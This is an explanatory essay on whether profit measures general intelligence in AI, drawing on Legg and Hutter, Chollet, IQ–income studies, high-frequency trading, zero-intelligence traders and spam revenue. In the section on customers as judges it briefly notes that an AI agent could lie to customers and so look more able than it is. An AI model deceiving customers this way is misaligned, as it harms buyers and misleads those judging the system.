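# Whether profitability is a valid proxy for general intelligence in AI

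## What is claimed when profit is used to measure general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess, and cannot transfer its ability to others. Developers, investors and governments want to know how general a given system is, but they have no agreed way of finding out, and AGI has no universally accepted definition (Fortune, 2026). Some proposals use money as the test. Under these proposals, an AI system is generally intelligent, or close to it, if it can run a business at a profit, if the company selling it earns enough, or if employers would pay for most of the work it can do.

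### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions of intelligence that psychologists had offered and looked for what they had in common. Most tied intelligence to an individual's ability to succeed, or "profit", in surroundings that the individual could not fully know in advance. Profit here means reaching a goal of any sort, whether that is passing exams or staying alive, and money is only one case. Their summary is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

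$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

π stands for the system under test, which can be anything that takes in the history so far and picks a next action. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going. In one example, someone tosses two coins, the player guesses how many heads will show, and a right guess wins the coins. V is the total reward that the system collects in μ on average, and the formula covers only environments in which that total can never exceed 1. Suppose the prize in the coin game is 1/2 in the first round and halves every round after, so that a player who is always right collects 1 altogether. With fair coins, always guessing one head gives V = 1/2, and guessing at random gives V = 1/3.

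E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and Σ means adding up over all of them. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Each gets a weight, 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. This is in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the system's universal intelligence.

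In this formula, a market is one environment, with prices and customers' replies as the observations and income as the reward. However well a system trades, its success adds a single term to the sum, no larger than the market's weight. If 30 bits were enough to describe the market, far fewer than a real one would need, a perfect trader would gain about one billionth from it, on a scale that cannot exceed 1. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V is very high in chess and low everywhere else, so its Υ is very low, lower even than that of a crude learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and mostly repeats the most rewarded one.

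*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. Someone who shared that objection might give markets a far larger weight because people care more about markets than about coin games. Even then, as long as many environments carry some weight, success in one of them is only part of general intelligence.

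Earnings may still carry information about the other terms. If systems that do well in a given market nearly always do well elsewhere too, then even a tiny term could be a good indicator of the whole sum. But whether they do has to be tested on the systems people actually build, because it doesn't follow from the formula.

V also differs from a bank balance because it averages over what might happen, whereas a business runs once. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins each note by saying "Yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does, which the player could not have known. A less intelligent player who has noticed no pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player's choice more intelligent,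 because they hold that intelligence lies in taking the actions one would expect to succeed.

Υ is a definition, not a test. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a different worry, namely that skill by itself tells us little unless we know how the system came by it. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes the following quantity, and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in some chosen scope:

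$$\text{value of the task} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how far the behaviour that works in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. If repeating the behaviour from training is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.

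Two trading systems could earn the same amount in the same year and still differ greatly in intelligence on Chollet's measure, if engineers filled one with hand-written rules and decades of price data while the other worked out how to trade from a few weeks of observation. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or unlimited training data, and his example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

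When a person plays chess at a high level, we rightly infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used her general abilities to learn it. We make the same inference about someone who has built a business from nothing, which is why profit looks like a natural test of intelligence. Chollet argues that the inference fails for machines, because they need not reach competence the way humans do. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. Much of the dispute over profit is about whether running a business is such a task.

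Legg and Hutter want one absolute scale of intelligence for every possible system, while Chollet would test only the range of things that humans deal with. He compares the mind to the body. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but cannot survive on the surface of Venus, and human intelligence is likewise general only within the human range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's benchmark, a set of abstract visual puzzles, may measure aptitude at that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. More recent proposals also emphasize breadth. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes as its starting point, requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take a well-educated adult as the standard and score ten cognitive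 abilities at 10% each. They say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is something people measure in place of something they cannot measure directly. A traveller who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using the queue as a proxy for good food, because she can see the queue from the street but cannot taste the food. The validity of a test is the degree to which its result supports the conclusion someone draws from it, in this case that the food is good. The queue is a less valid test when something other than the food affects its length. A bad restaurant may have a queue because it is the only one open near the station, which is a false positive. An excellent restaurant on a back street may have no customers, which is a false negative.

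When profit is used as a test for general intelligence, a false positive is a system that makes money without being generally intelligent, and a false negative is a generally intelligent system that does not make money. False positives count against inferring that a system is generally intelligent because it makes money, while false negatives count against inferring that it is not because it makes none. Someone could reasonably accept one inference and reject the other.

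Legg and Hutter hold that a valid test should agree with other signs of intelligence and should predict something beyond itself, as the early intelligence tests predicted how children would do at school. They also note that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on earth. Profit, like number of offspring, has many causes, and intelligence is only one of them. Chollet recommends checking a test's validity statistically, by comparing success on the test with success on a range of real-world tasks. For a profit test, that would mean measuring the earnings of many systems, separately measuring the range of tasks each can do, and checking whether the two are correlated.

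One can also avoid the question by defining AGI as a system that earns a certain sum. Profit is then not a proxy for anything, so there is no validity to assess. Legg and Hutter give a reason to resist this kind of definition. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, anyone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all, and we would have to call it random. A definition of AGI by profit can be gamed in the same way. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

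### Whose money?

People who connect money with general intelligence make at least three different claims, and they often run them together.

The own-earnings claim is that an AI agent is general if it makes money itself. An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of this type in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. According to Fortune (2023), the AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising a product, drawing up an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. Suleyman did not present this as a test of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, his target was "artificial capable intelligence", the ability to carry out complex tasks independently, so anyone who cites the test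 as a measure of general intelligence goes further than he did. In 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman did propose a yardstick for AGI of this type when he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang's answer, that AGI had already arrived, made headlines.

The developer-earnings claim is that the profit of the company that builds an AI system can measure the system's general intelligence. Its best-known form is the reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which ties AGI to about $100 billion in profit. The AI need not run a business itself. Millions of customers may each use it for something small, and the company's prices, sales staff and rivals all affect its profit.

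The market-value claim measures a system by what the tasks it can do are worth on the labour market, whether or not anyone has earned money from it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a more exact version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes his Economic Turing Test for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

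Of the three, the market-value claim is closest to the definitions above, because "most" work spans a great many environments and no single trick works in all of them. In effect, it replaces the weights in Legg and Hutter's sum with prices. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a definition built on economically valuable work assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable, which is a value judgement rather than a finding about minds. Caring for one's own children, for example, is unpaid and would get no weight, though it takes a good deal of adaptation.

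The same system can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A model that could do half of all paid work would satisfy the market-value claim even if its makers gave it away and went bankrupt. A company could make large profits from a model that only drafts emails, but those profits would not show whether the model could keep a shop solvent for a month.

### Profit, revenue and return

People also use the word "profit" for several different quantities. Revenue is income before costs. Profit is income minus all costs, which for an AI agent include the computing that runs it. Return is profit relative to the capital invested.

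Suppose an AI agent starts an online shop with $100,000 and sells $1 million of goods in its first year. It spends $900,000 on stock, shipping and advertising and $60,000 on its own computing, so its profit is $40,000, a 40% return on its starting money. If the computing had cost $120,000, revenue would have been the same but the shop would have lost $20,000. If the agent had started with $4 million and made the same $40,000, its return would have been 1%, and it would be hard to credit it with much skill.

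Reports do not always distinguish profit from other financial measures. Fortune describes Suleyman's AI as turning $100,000 into $1 million, which is a profit of $900,000, while The Decoder describes it as making a profit of $1 million on the same stake. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes the $100 billion Microsoft–OpenAI threshold as profits, whereas The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as returns to early investors, a different quantity. Fridman uses a company's valuation, the price that buyers would put on the whole company. That price depends largely on expected future earnings, so a start-up can reach $1 billion without ever having made a profit.

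## Why might making money be good evidence of general ability?

The case for the proxy rests on the variety of problems a business has to solve. Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop for a year. It has to predict what people will want in six months, negotiate a lower price with a manufacturer, write a listing that makes strangers want the product, and keep enough cash to pay the shipper. If a container arrives with half the goods broken, the agent has to notice, decide whether to refund customers now or wait for the insurer, and get the supplier to pay for the damage. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a market is a single environment, but the agent faces all these problems within it, and nobody lists them in advance. Chollet gives credit only for coping with situations that differ from those in training, and an ordinary year in business produces plenty of them.

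A business also fails if any essential part of it fails. Suppose the shop depends on ten kinds of work and the agent has a 90% chance of doing each one well enough, independently of the rest. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 90%. An agent that is superb at nine kinds of work and hopeless at the tenth may earn nothing, but it could still score 90% on a test that averages ten separate scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does. A lasting profit would therefore be evidence about the agent's weakest skill, which an average can hide. This calculation overstates the case a little, because the owner of a business can often choose which skills it needs. A shop can pay a bookkeeper, or sell something that customers rarely send back.

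Written tests become less useful over time because their questions and answers may end up in the training data for later models, and because they no longer separate systems once several score close to 100%. A market has no fixed set of answers to memorize. If an agent discovers that a certain phone case sells well at $20, other sellers will copy the case and charge $15, and the agent will have to think of something else. Profit also has no maximum, since a business that made $1 million could have made $2 million. The test gets harder as rivals improve. This makes profits from different years hard to compare, because earning $40,000 may take much more skill in one year than in another.

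Customers are good judges of an AI agent's work because they lose money when it is bad. A developer loses nothing by grading its own model generously, but a customer who pays $20 for a phone case that cracks has lost $20. She will want a refund and may leave a bad review, so it is hard to win her over with an answer that merely sounds right. She can still fall for a lie, and an agent that lies to her will look more able than it is.

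### "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

The old taunt "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" makes a similar argument. The economist Deirdre McCloskey (1990) called it the American question, named her book *If You're So Smart* after it, and put it to experts who claim to know enough to predict or steer the economy. According to a review of the book by FEE, an American free-market foundation, she argued that economists who really knew where interest rates were heading would be busy trading on what they knew. Bond prices rise when interest rates fall, so anyone who was sure that rates would fall next month could buy bonds today and sell them at a profit. An economist who gives that forecast away to a newspaper is probably not that sure of it.

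The economist David Henderson considers the question an inappropriate reply to academics such as the law professor Eric Posner, who claim to have spotted large profit opportunities in markets. Donald Boudreaux disagreed on the blog Cafe Hayek (2021), arguing that McCloskey's logic applies just as well to scholars who say they can fine-tune a particular market, including the labour market, because they too claim knowledge that would be worth money.

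McCloskey's argument is strongest against a claim to have specific knowledge that has a price. It is much weaker against a claim to be intelligent, because an intelligent person may want something other than money. Jay Zagorsky, a research scientist at Ohio State University, remarked that professors tend to be very smart, yet one sees few Rolls-Royces in university car parks. An AI agent instructed to make money has been given that goal, so its failure is better evidence of inability than a professor's lack of wealth is, though the agent may have lacked capital or legal permission rather than skill.

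The question "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" assumes that smart people get rich. If they do, then someone who isn't rich isn't smart, but it doesn't follow that everyone who is rich is smart. People who would call an AI general because it made money are relying on that second claim. So is anyone who cites a developer's profits as evidence that its AI is general, even if a general AI would earn its developer trillions.

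A defender of the proxy can reply that profitability can be evidence of general ability without proving it. If hardly anything except general ability made people rich, wealth would be a very good sign of it. Researchers have measured how good a sign of general ability wealth is in people.

### Intelligence and income

Most of this research uses IQ tests, which cover only part of general intelligence if that means doing well across a wide range of tasks. But people who do better on one mental task tend to do better on others as well, a pattern the psychologist John Carroll found throughout 460 sets of test data. A person's score on a few tasks is therefore some evidence of how well they would do on the rest.

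Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints his 2007 meta-analysis of the link between test scores and later success. He included only studies that recorded people's success at least three years after testing them, so a good job could not have raised the test scores. He also left out samples drawn from a single company, occupation or college, because people in such samples resemble one another, which makes the link look weaker than it is. After he corrected for measurement error, the correlation between intelligence and income was 0.20 across 31 samples with 58,758 people, most of them American. When he kept only people tested before the age of 19 whose income was recorded after the age of 29, the correlation was 0.23 across 15 samples with 29,152 people.

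A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear connection, and 1 means that each predicts the other perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other. Differences in test scores therefore account for about 4% of the variation in income if the correlation is 0.20, and about 5% if it is 0.23. If scores and incomes both followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.20, the higher earner of two people picked at random would also have the higher score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

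Intelligence predicted education (a correlation of 0.56) and occupational status (0.43) better than it predicted income. Income is hard to predict from anything. The best predictor that Strenze cites from another meta-analysis was educational level, at 0.29, and parental income did no better than intelligence. Intelligence is arguably among the better predictors of income we have, but the link is too weak to work out how able a person is from her income.

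Strenze also estimated that the true correlation with income varies widely around his averages, from about zero to 0.40 across populations. It varies with age too. The correlation was 0.01 among people in their early twenties, rose to 0.31 in the late thirties, and then settled at around 0.24. It is presumably low at first because many of the most able 22-year-olds are still studying, and because people take years to find work that suits their abilities. If something similar holds for businesses, a short profit test would be weaker evidence of ability than a long one.

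One result in the same thesis complicates the idea that a business tests intelligence by combining many skills. Strenze cites a meta-analysis of five studies, with 862 people, in which intelligence had a correlation of only 0.07 with success in negotiation. Negotiation may call on abilities that IQ tests miss, in which case profit would measure something broader than IQ. Or the outcome may depend mostly on who has the stronger bargaining position.

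### Income is not wealth

Income is the money a person receives during a year, while wealth is what they own minus their debts. Several proposed AI tests look more like measures of wealth, since they give an agent some money and count what it has at the end.

Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007) looked at both, using a survey that had followed the same Americans since 1979. Of these, 7,403 had reported their finances in 2004 and taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test that researchers often use to measure intelligence (Ohio State University, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds*, 2007). With other factors held constant, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, so the difference between an IQ of 100 and 130 corresponds to about $7,000 to $18,500. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*,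 gives the correlation between IQ and income in Zagorsky's data as 0.30, which is somewhat higher than Strenze's average but still leaves 91% of the variation in income unexplained.

Zagorsky found no strong link between intelligence and wealth. Scientific American reported that people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110, and that the result held after Zagorsky accounted for education, job status and smoking. Among people with an IQ above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% had missed payments. The share who had reached a card's limit was highest, at 12.1%, among people with an IQ of 90, but it rose and fell irregularly across the IQ scale.

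Zagorsky suspected that people with high scores saved less of what they earned, though his data could not show whether that was the reason. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reported that divorce cut net worth by more than $28,000 in his study, while an additional year of schooling, beyond a certain point, went with more than $2,200 in additional net worth. Luck also affects how rich people become. People reported their own wealth, and few of us know exactly what we own, so errors may have hidden a weak link between scores and wealth, though probably not a strong one. If these results are any guide, a final balance is weaker evidence of ability than earnings are.

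### Do the highest earners have the highest ability?

Strenze and Zagorsky mostly started from people's intelligence and asked how much money they went on to make. Judging an AI by its profit means reasoning in the other direction, from money to ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) did this with Swedish records in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. They compared the scores of about 59,000 men on a compulsory military test with their later wages.

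Overall, the link between ability and wages was strong. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which on a bell curve is higher than about 84% of people. The men in the top 1% of earners even scored slightly worse than those just below them. The sociologists, quoted in Fortune, concluded that they had found no evidence that people on extraordinary wages were more deserving than people on half as much. Their data covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) noted, so they could not rule out that top pay goes with some other ability.

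*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary paper, soon challenged the plateau. It repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, for up to 336,000 men in its strictest sample. The Finnish and Swedish results were very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but above it the Finnish curve became steeper instead of flattening. Men in the top 1% of earners scored at the 80th percentile of the test on average, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

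Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg in a published reply that added Norway and covered more than 350,000 men in each country. In the abstract, which the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) quoted in his blog post *IQ matters more at the very top*, they report that the link between ability and earnings was steepest among the top earners, and that almost none of those earners had the lowest test scores.

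Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö wondered whether well-paid Swedes might receive more of their income in forms that do not count as wages, or whether future high earners there took the test less seriously, but he called the difference a mystery. If Keuschnigg and colleagues are right, a man earning €200,000 is probably no cleverer than one earning €70,000. The Finnish and Norwegian results suggest that he is probably cleverer. Both sides accept that men with high wages, as a group, score well above average.

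Terviö found that individual scores varied widely at every level of earnings. A man at the 10th percentile of earnings who outscored three quarters of the men earning as little as he did would also score slightly higher than the typical man at the 80th percentile of earnings. Among roughly the poorest 40% of earners, average ability hardly changed with income. At the very bottom it even fell slightly as income rose, and Terviö guessed that this was because some able men had almost no recorded earnings after falling ill or moving abroad.

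Pay can also rise without any rise in ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* used Swedish test scores and American data to test whether financial workers' pay surged in recent decades because they had become more talented. It found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or at the top. The paper's explanation is that financial workers were collecting rising rents, meaning pay beyond what their skills would earn elsewhere.

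The Nordic studies deal mainly with wages, and a wage-earner has an employer who chose her and can correct her mistakes. Terviö did count income from the men's own businesses, but leaving it out made little difference to his results. So the studies provide little evidence about whether people who run profitable businesses are unusually able.

### Why a human correlation may not transfer to machines

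Even if better data showed a correlation of 0.8 between ability and business profit, it would still be a correlation among human beings. Nearly everyone in such a study can follow a conversation, find their way around a strange town, tell when a friend is upset, and learn a new job by watching someone do it. The study would compare the incomes of people who already share these abilities. A stranger who has made a million dollars can very likely do a wide range of things, but we could conclude that just as confidently without knowing about the money.

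People who do well on one task tend to do well on others because of how they grow up and what they inherit. An AI system need not share this tendency. Engineers can build one that prices insurance very well and can do nothing else, which has never been true of a person. The tendency may still hold for some kinds of AI, such as models trained on a vast range of text.

Strenze describes three explanations for the link between test scores and pay in people. A general ability to solve problems might raise both, well-off parents might raise both, or colleges and employers might select people by their test scores, so that a good score itself leads to a good job. Studies that hold parents' education, occupation and income constant still find that intelligence has an effect of its own, but they also find that family background does. Only the first explanation gives us much reason to expect the same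 link in an AI. The second doesn't apply because an AI has no parents. A version of the third could apply if customers bought from an AI because it had topped a well-known benchmark, but its sales would then rise with its test scores even if it ran the business no better than its rivals.

The shared-competence argument can also support profitability as a proxy. Strenze excluded samples of similar people because similarity shrinks a correlation, and all humans are similar compared with the range from a pocket calculator to a generally intelligent machine. In a study that included calculators, chess programs and beetles along with people, only the people could run a shop, so the correlation between making money and general ability would be close to perfect. Strenze's 0.20 is therefore consistent with the claim that making money takes general ability. It mostly shows that, among people who already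 have that ability, a little more makes little difference to their pay.

This defence works only if few or no narrow systems make money. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, ten of them generally intelligent, and five of those ten make a profit. If 1% of the 90 narrow systems also make a profit, that is about one system, and a profitable system picked at random has about an 85% chance of being general. If 10% of the narrow systems make a profit, that is nine systems, and the chance falls to 36%. We cannot use studies of people to judge which rate is closer to the truth, because they include no one who earns money through narrow ability alone. Narrow machines that make money do exist, and high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, are among the best known.

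## Can a narrow system make money?

A parking meter takes in money all day and can do nothing else. Nobody treats its earnings as a sign of intelligence, because they come from its location and the law that lets the city charge for parking. Programs that decide when to buy and at what price are harder cases because they look more like people running a business. If such a program can earn steadily with no other abilities, we can't use profit alone to determine whether a system is narrow or general.

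### Trading faster than everyone else

A market maker is a trader who offers to buy and sell a share all day, so that investors can trade immediately. Suppose a program offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell it at $10.01. One investor sells the program 100 shares at $10.00, and a second later another buys 100 shares from it at $10.01. The program has made $1 and holds no shares. The gap between its two prices is called the spread, and the program earns it by being available whenever somebody wants to trade.

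A trading program does not need to evaluate the company whose shares it trades. *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers* describes one such trader, which took part in 14.4% of all trades across two markets and started and ended most days with a net position of zero.

Market making becomes risky when the price moves. Suppose good news raises the share's value to $10.05. Until the program cancels its old offer, anyone can buy from it at $10.01, and it loses 4 cents a share. A fast program cancels its offer in time and can also buy at $10.01 from a slower one. It doesn't have to understand the news to do either. It can watch the price of a contract that follows the whole share index and, when that price jumps, trade the individual shares before their prices catch up.

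High-frequency trading can be very profitable. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) found that 31 firms earned over $29 million in one month from a single contract on the S&P 500 share index. Virtu Financial, an American market maker, caused a stir in 2014 when it prepared to sell shares to the public and revealed that it had lost money on only one trading day in five years (Fortune, 2015), or one day out of 1,238.

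A trading program that is barely better than a coin toss on each trade can make money almost every day. In the first quarter of 2014, Virtu averaged about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6% of them made no profit. Suppose each trade gains or loses one cent, independently of the others, and has a 50.4% chance of gaining. The average gain is 0.008 cents a trade, which adds up to $256 over 3.2 million trades. Chance typically moves the daily total by about $18 in either direction, so a losing day would require an unlucky swing about 14 times that size. Real trades differ in size, and one event can affect thousands of them at once, so Virtu's true margin of safety was smaller. Virtu's five years of almost daily profits are also far too long a record to attribute to luck, unlike the short records on which people sometimes judge language models that trade shares.

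Virtu Financial's *2025 Annual Report* lists adjusted net trading income of $2,145 million for the year, or $8.6 million a day. This is the company's own measure and is closer to revenue than profit, but the firm also reported a 65% margin before interest, tax and similar items.

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) measures how much of high-frequency traders' income depends on speed. It covers 16 high-frequency firms, using the Swedish financial regulator's records of every trade in 25 large Swedish companies' shares from 2010 to 2014, with the traders' identities. It estimates a firm's reaction time from cases in which another trader accepted one of the firm's standing offers and the firm then sent an order of its own for the same share on the same exchange. The estimate is the delay in the very quickest of these cases, which for the fastest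 firm was about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 and about 10 in 2014.

Firms outside the five fastest took in an average of 10,894 Swedish kronor a day, or about $1,400 at the exchange rate of late 2014. Being in the top five added 15,451 kronor, and being the fastest added a further 24,639. The fastest firm took in nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. These estimates are adjusted for differences in how the firms traded and how much risk they carried.

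The fastest firms reached more opportunities before their rivals did and so made more trades, but they did not earn clearly more for each krona they traded. A firm's speed relative to its rivals also mattered more than its reaction time. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for whether a firm was among the fastest, its speed in microseconds made no clear difference to its revenue. If every firm halved its reaction time, the ranking would stay the same, and presumably so would each firm's share of the money.

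A firm might be both fast and clever, so Baron and colleagues looked for changes in speed alone. In 2011 and 2012 the Stockholm exchange offered traders faster connections to its computers. Three firms then moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and the ones that moved up improved their revenue more. Baron and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because there were so few firms. They measured revenue rather than profit because the regulator's records contained no costs. To check whether equipment costs might cancel out the extra revenue, they examined the published accounts of five large trading firms. Trading profits were between 27.4% and 64.5% of trading revenue, and firms with more revenue did not spend a larger share of it on fixed costs such as technology.

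These results weaken one argument for the profit test, that rivals copy anything that works and so force a business to keep finding new ideas. In the Swedish data, firms entered the market and the leaders' reaction times fell, but revenue stayed concentrated in a few firms throughout the five years. The fastest firm gets to a trade first, however fast its rivals become. Newcomers were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Competition forced the firms to improve, but mostly by getting faster.

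### Traders that bid at random

High-frequency programs are very good at their one task, but Gode and Sunder (1993) asked how a market would perform if its traders had no skill. They used a double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer has a private value, which is what the item is worth to her, and each seller has a cost. In place of human traders, they used "zero-intelligence" programs that picked their prices at random.

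Some of these programs had no budget constraint and could trade at a loss. Among those that had one, a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller offered a random price between its cost and some upper limit. Neither had any memory or tried to make a profit.

The measure of success was allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total possible. Suppose Ann values a book at $10 and Bob values it at $6, while Carol would sell her copy for as little as $3 and Dan would sell his for as little as $8. The total gain is largest, at $7, when Ann buys from Carol and the other two don't trade. If Ann buys from Dan and Bob buys from Carol, the gains are $2 and $3, so efficiency is 5/7, or 71%.

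The constrained random programs brought efficiency close to 100%. The example suggests why. Ann can bid up to $10 while Bob can't go above $6, so the highest bid is usually Ann's. Carol can ask as little as $3 while Dan can't go below $8, so the lowest asking price is usually Carol's. Ann and Carol, who ought to trade, therefore tend to do so without anyone arranging it. Bob and Dan can never trade with each other, because any price would leave one of them with a loss. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

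Ladley's review of the field describes how Becker had already deduced from a simpler model that the market itself can produce orderly results from traders with no individual rationality. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested the idea outside the laboratory by comparing a model of random orders with data from the London Stock Exchange.

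The constrained programs are a difficult example for anyone who wants to judge an AI by its profit. They choose prices at random under one rule, which forbids trading at a loss, so they would usually finish ahead of a program that never traded. Their profit comes from the values or costs that the experimenters assigned to them and from the way the auction matches buyers with sellers.

Later work has narrowed the original claim. Economic theory predicts that trades will settle near the price at which buyers want exactly as many items as sellers offer. *Zero is Not Enough*, by Cliff and Bruten, shows that random traders' average prices can be far from that price when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers and every seller has a cost of $3. Competition should push the price down to about $3, but random sellers ask for anything above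 $3, so the average price stays too high. Cliff and Bruten then designed a trader called "zero intelligence plus", which adapts its prices and does better.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the 1993 results but found that they depend on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's rules. Whether the budget constraint belongs to the market is also disputed. Gode and Sunder treated it as discipline imposed by the market, but it can equally be seen as the trader's knowledge of what the item is worth to it. On that reading, the programs have a little intelligence, though hardly general intelligence.

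The most important limit here is that random traders do well partly because they trade against one another. *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wright and Wellman) used a learning program to search for better strategies in markets populated by a few types of simple, non-adaptive trader, and found some. In a real stock market, a program also has no guaranteed private value for what it trades. If it quoted random prices on an exchange, it would soon be selling at a loss to trading firms such as Virtu. A program can therefore profit without intelligence, but this depends on a sheltered setting, so it makes sense to ask what setting an AI was in when it made its money.

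### Spam and scams

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, remains commercially viable despite a very low success rate. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured that rate in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers already sending spam. They changed the links in some of the messages to lead to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy that collected no personal or payment details. They sent no spam of their own and followed the campaign for 26 days.

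| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by receiving mail systems (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases, one for every 12.4 million messages, totaled $2,731.88, or just under $98 each. A company advertising by post would lose money at that rate. Kanich and colleagues put the cost of direct mail at $250 or more per thousand letters, so each $98 sale would cost about $3.1 million in mailings.

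The campaign was active on 19 of the 26 days and brought in about $144 per active day. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they were handling about 1.5% of the network, which implies revenue of about $9,500 a day for the whole network, and about $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending. An online pharmacy would probably pay about half of that, or $1.75 million, to whoever brought in the customers.

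Costs are harder to pin down. Spammers who sold their services at the time reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, while the pharmacy campaign brought in $7.86 per million, or about $3.93 after the pharmacy's share. Delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worth buying. Since the campaign continued anyway, Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves. The operators' main expense would then have been the labour of writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed was roughly the cost of two or three good programmers.

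The yearly figure is uncertain because it rests on only 28 attempted purchases. Chance alone could easily put the true number anywhere from about 19 to 40, which would make annual revenue anywhere from $2.3 million to $5 million. The copied shop showed an error page at the checkout, so nobody knows how many of the 28 would have paid. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns. *Show Me the Money*, a follow-up by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, still called the general understanding of such sales "poor at best". But even the low estimate is a lot of money for software that cannot answer a customer's question.

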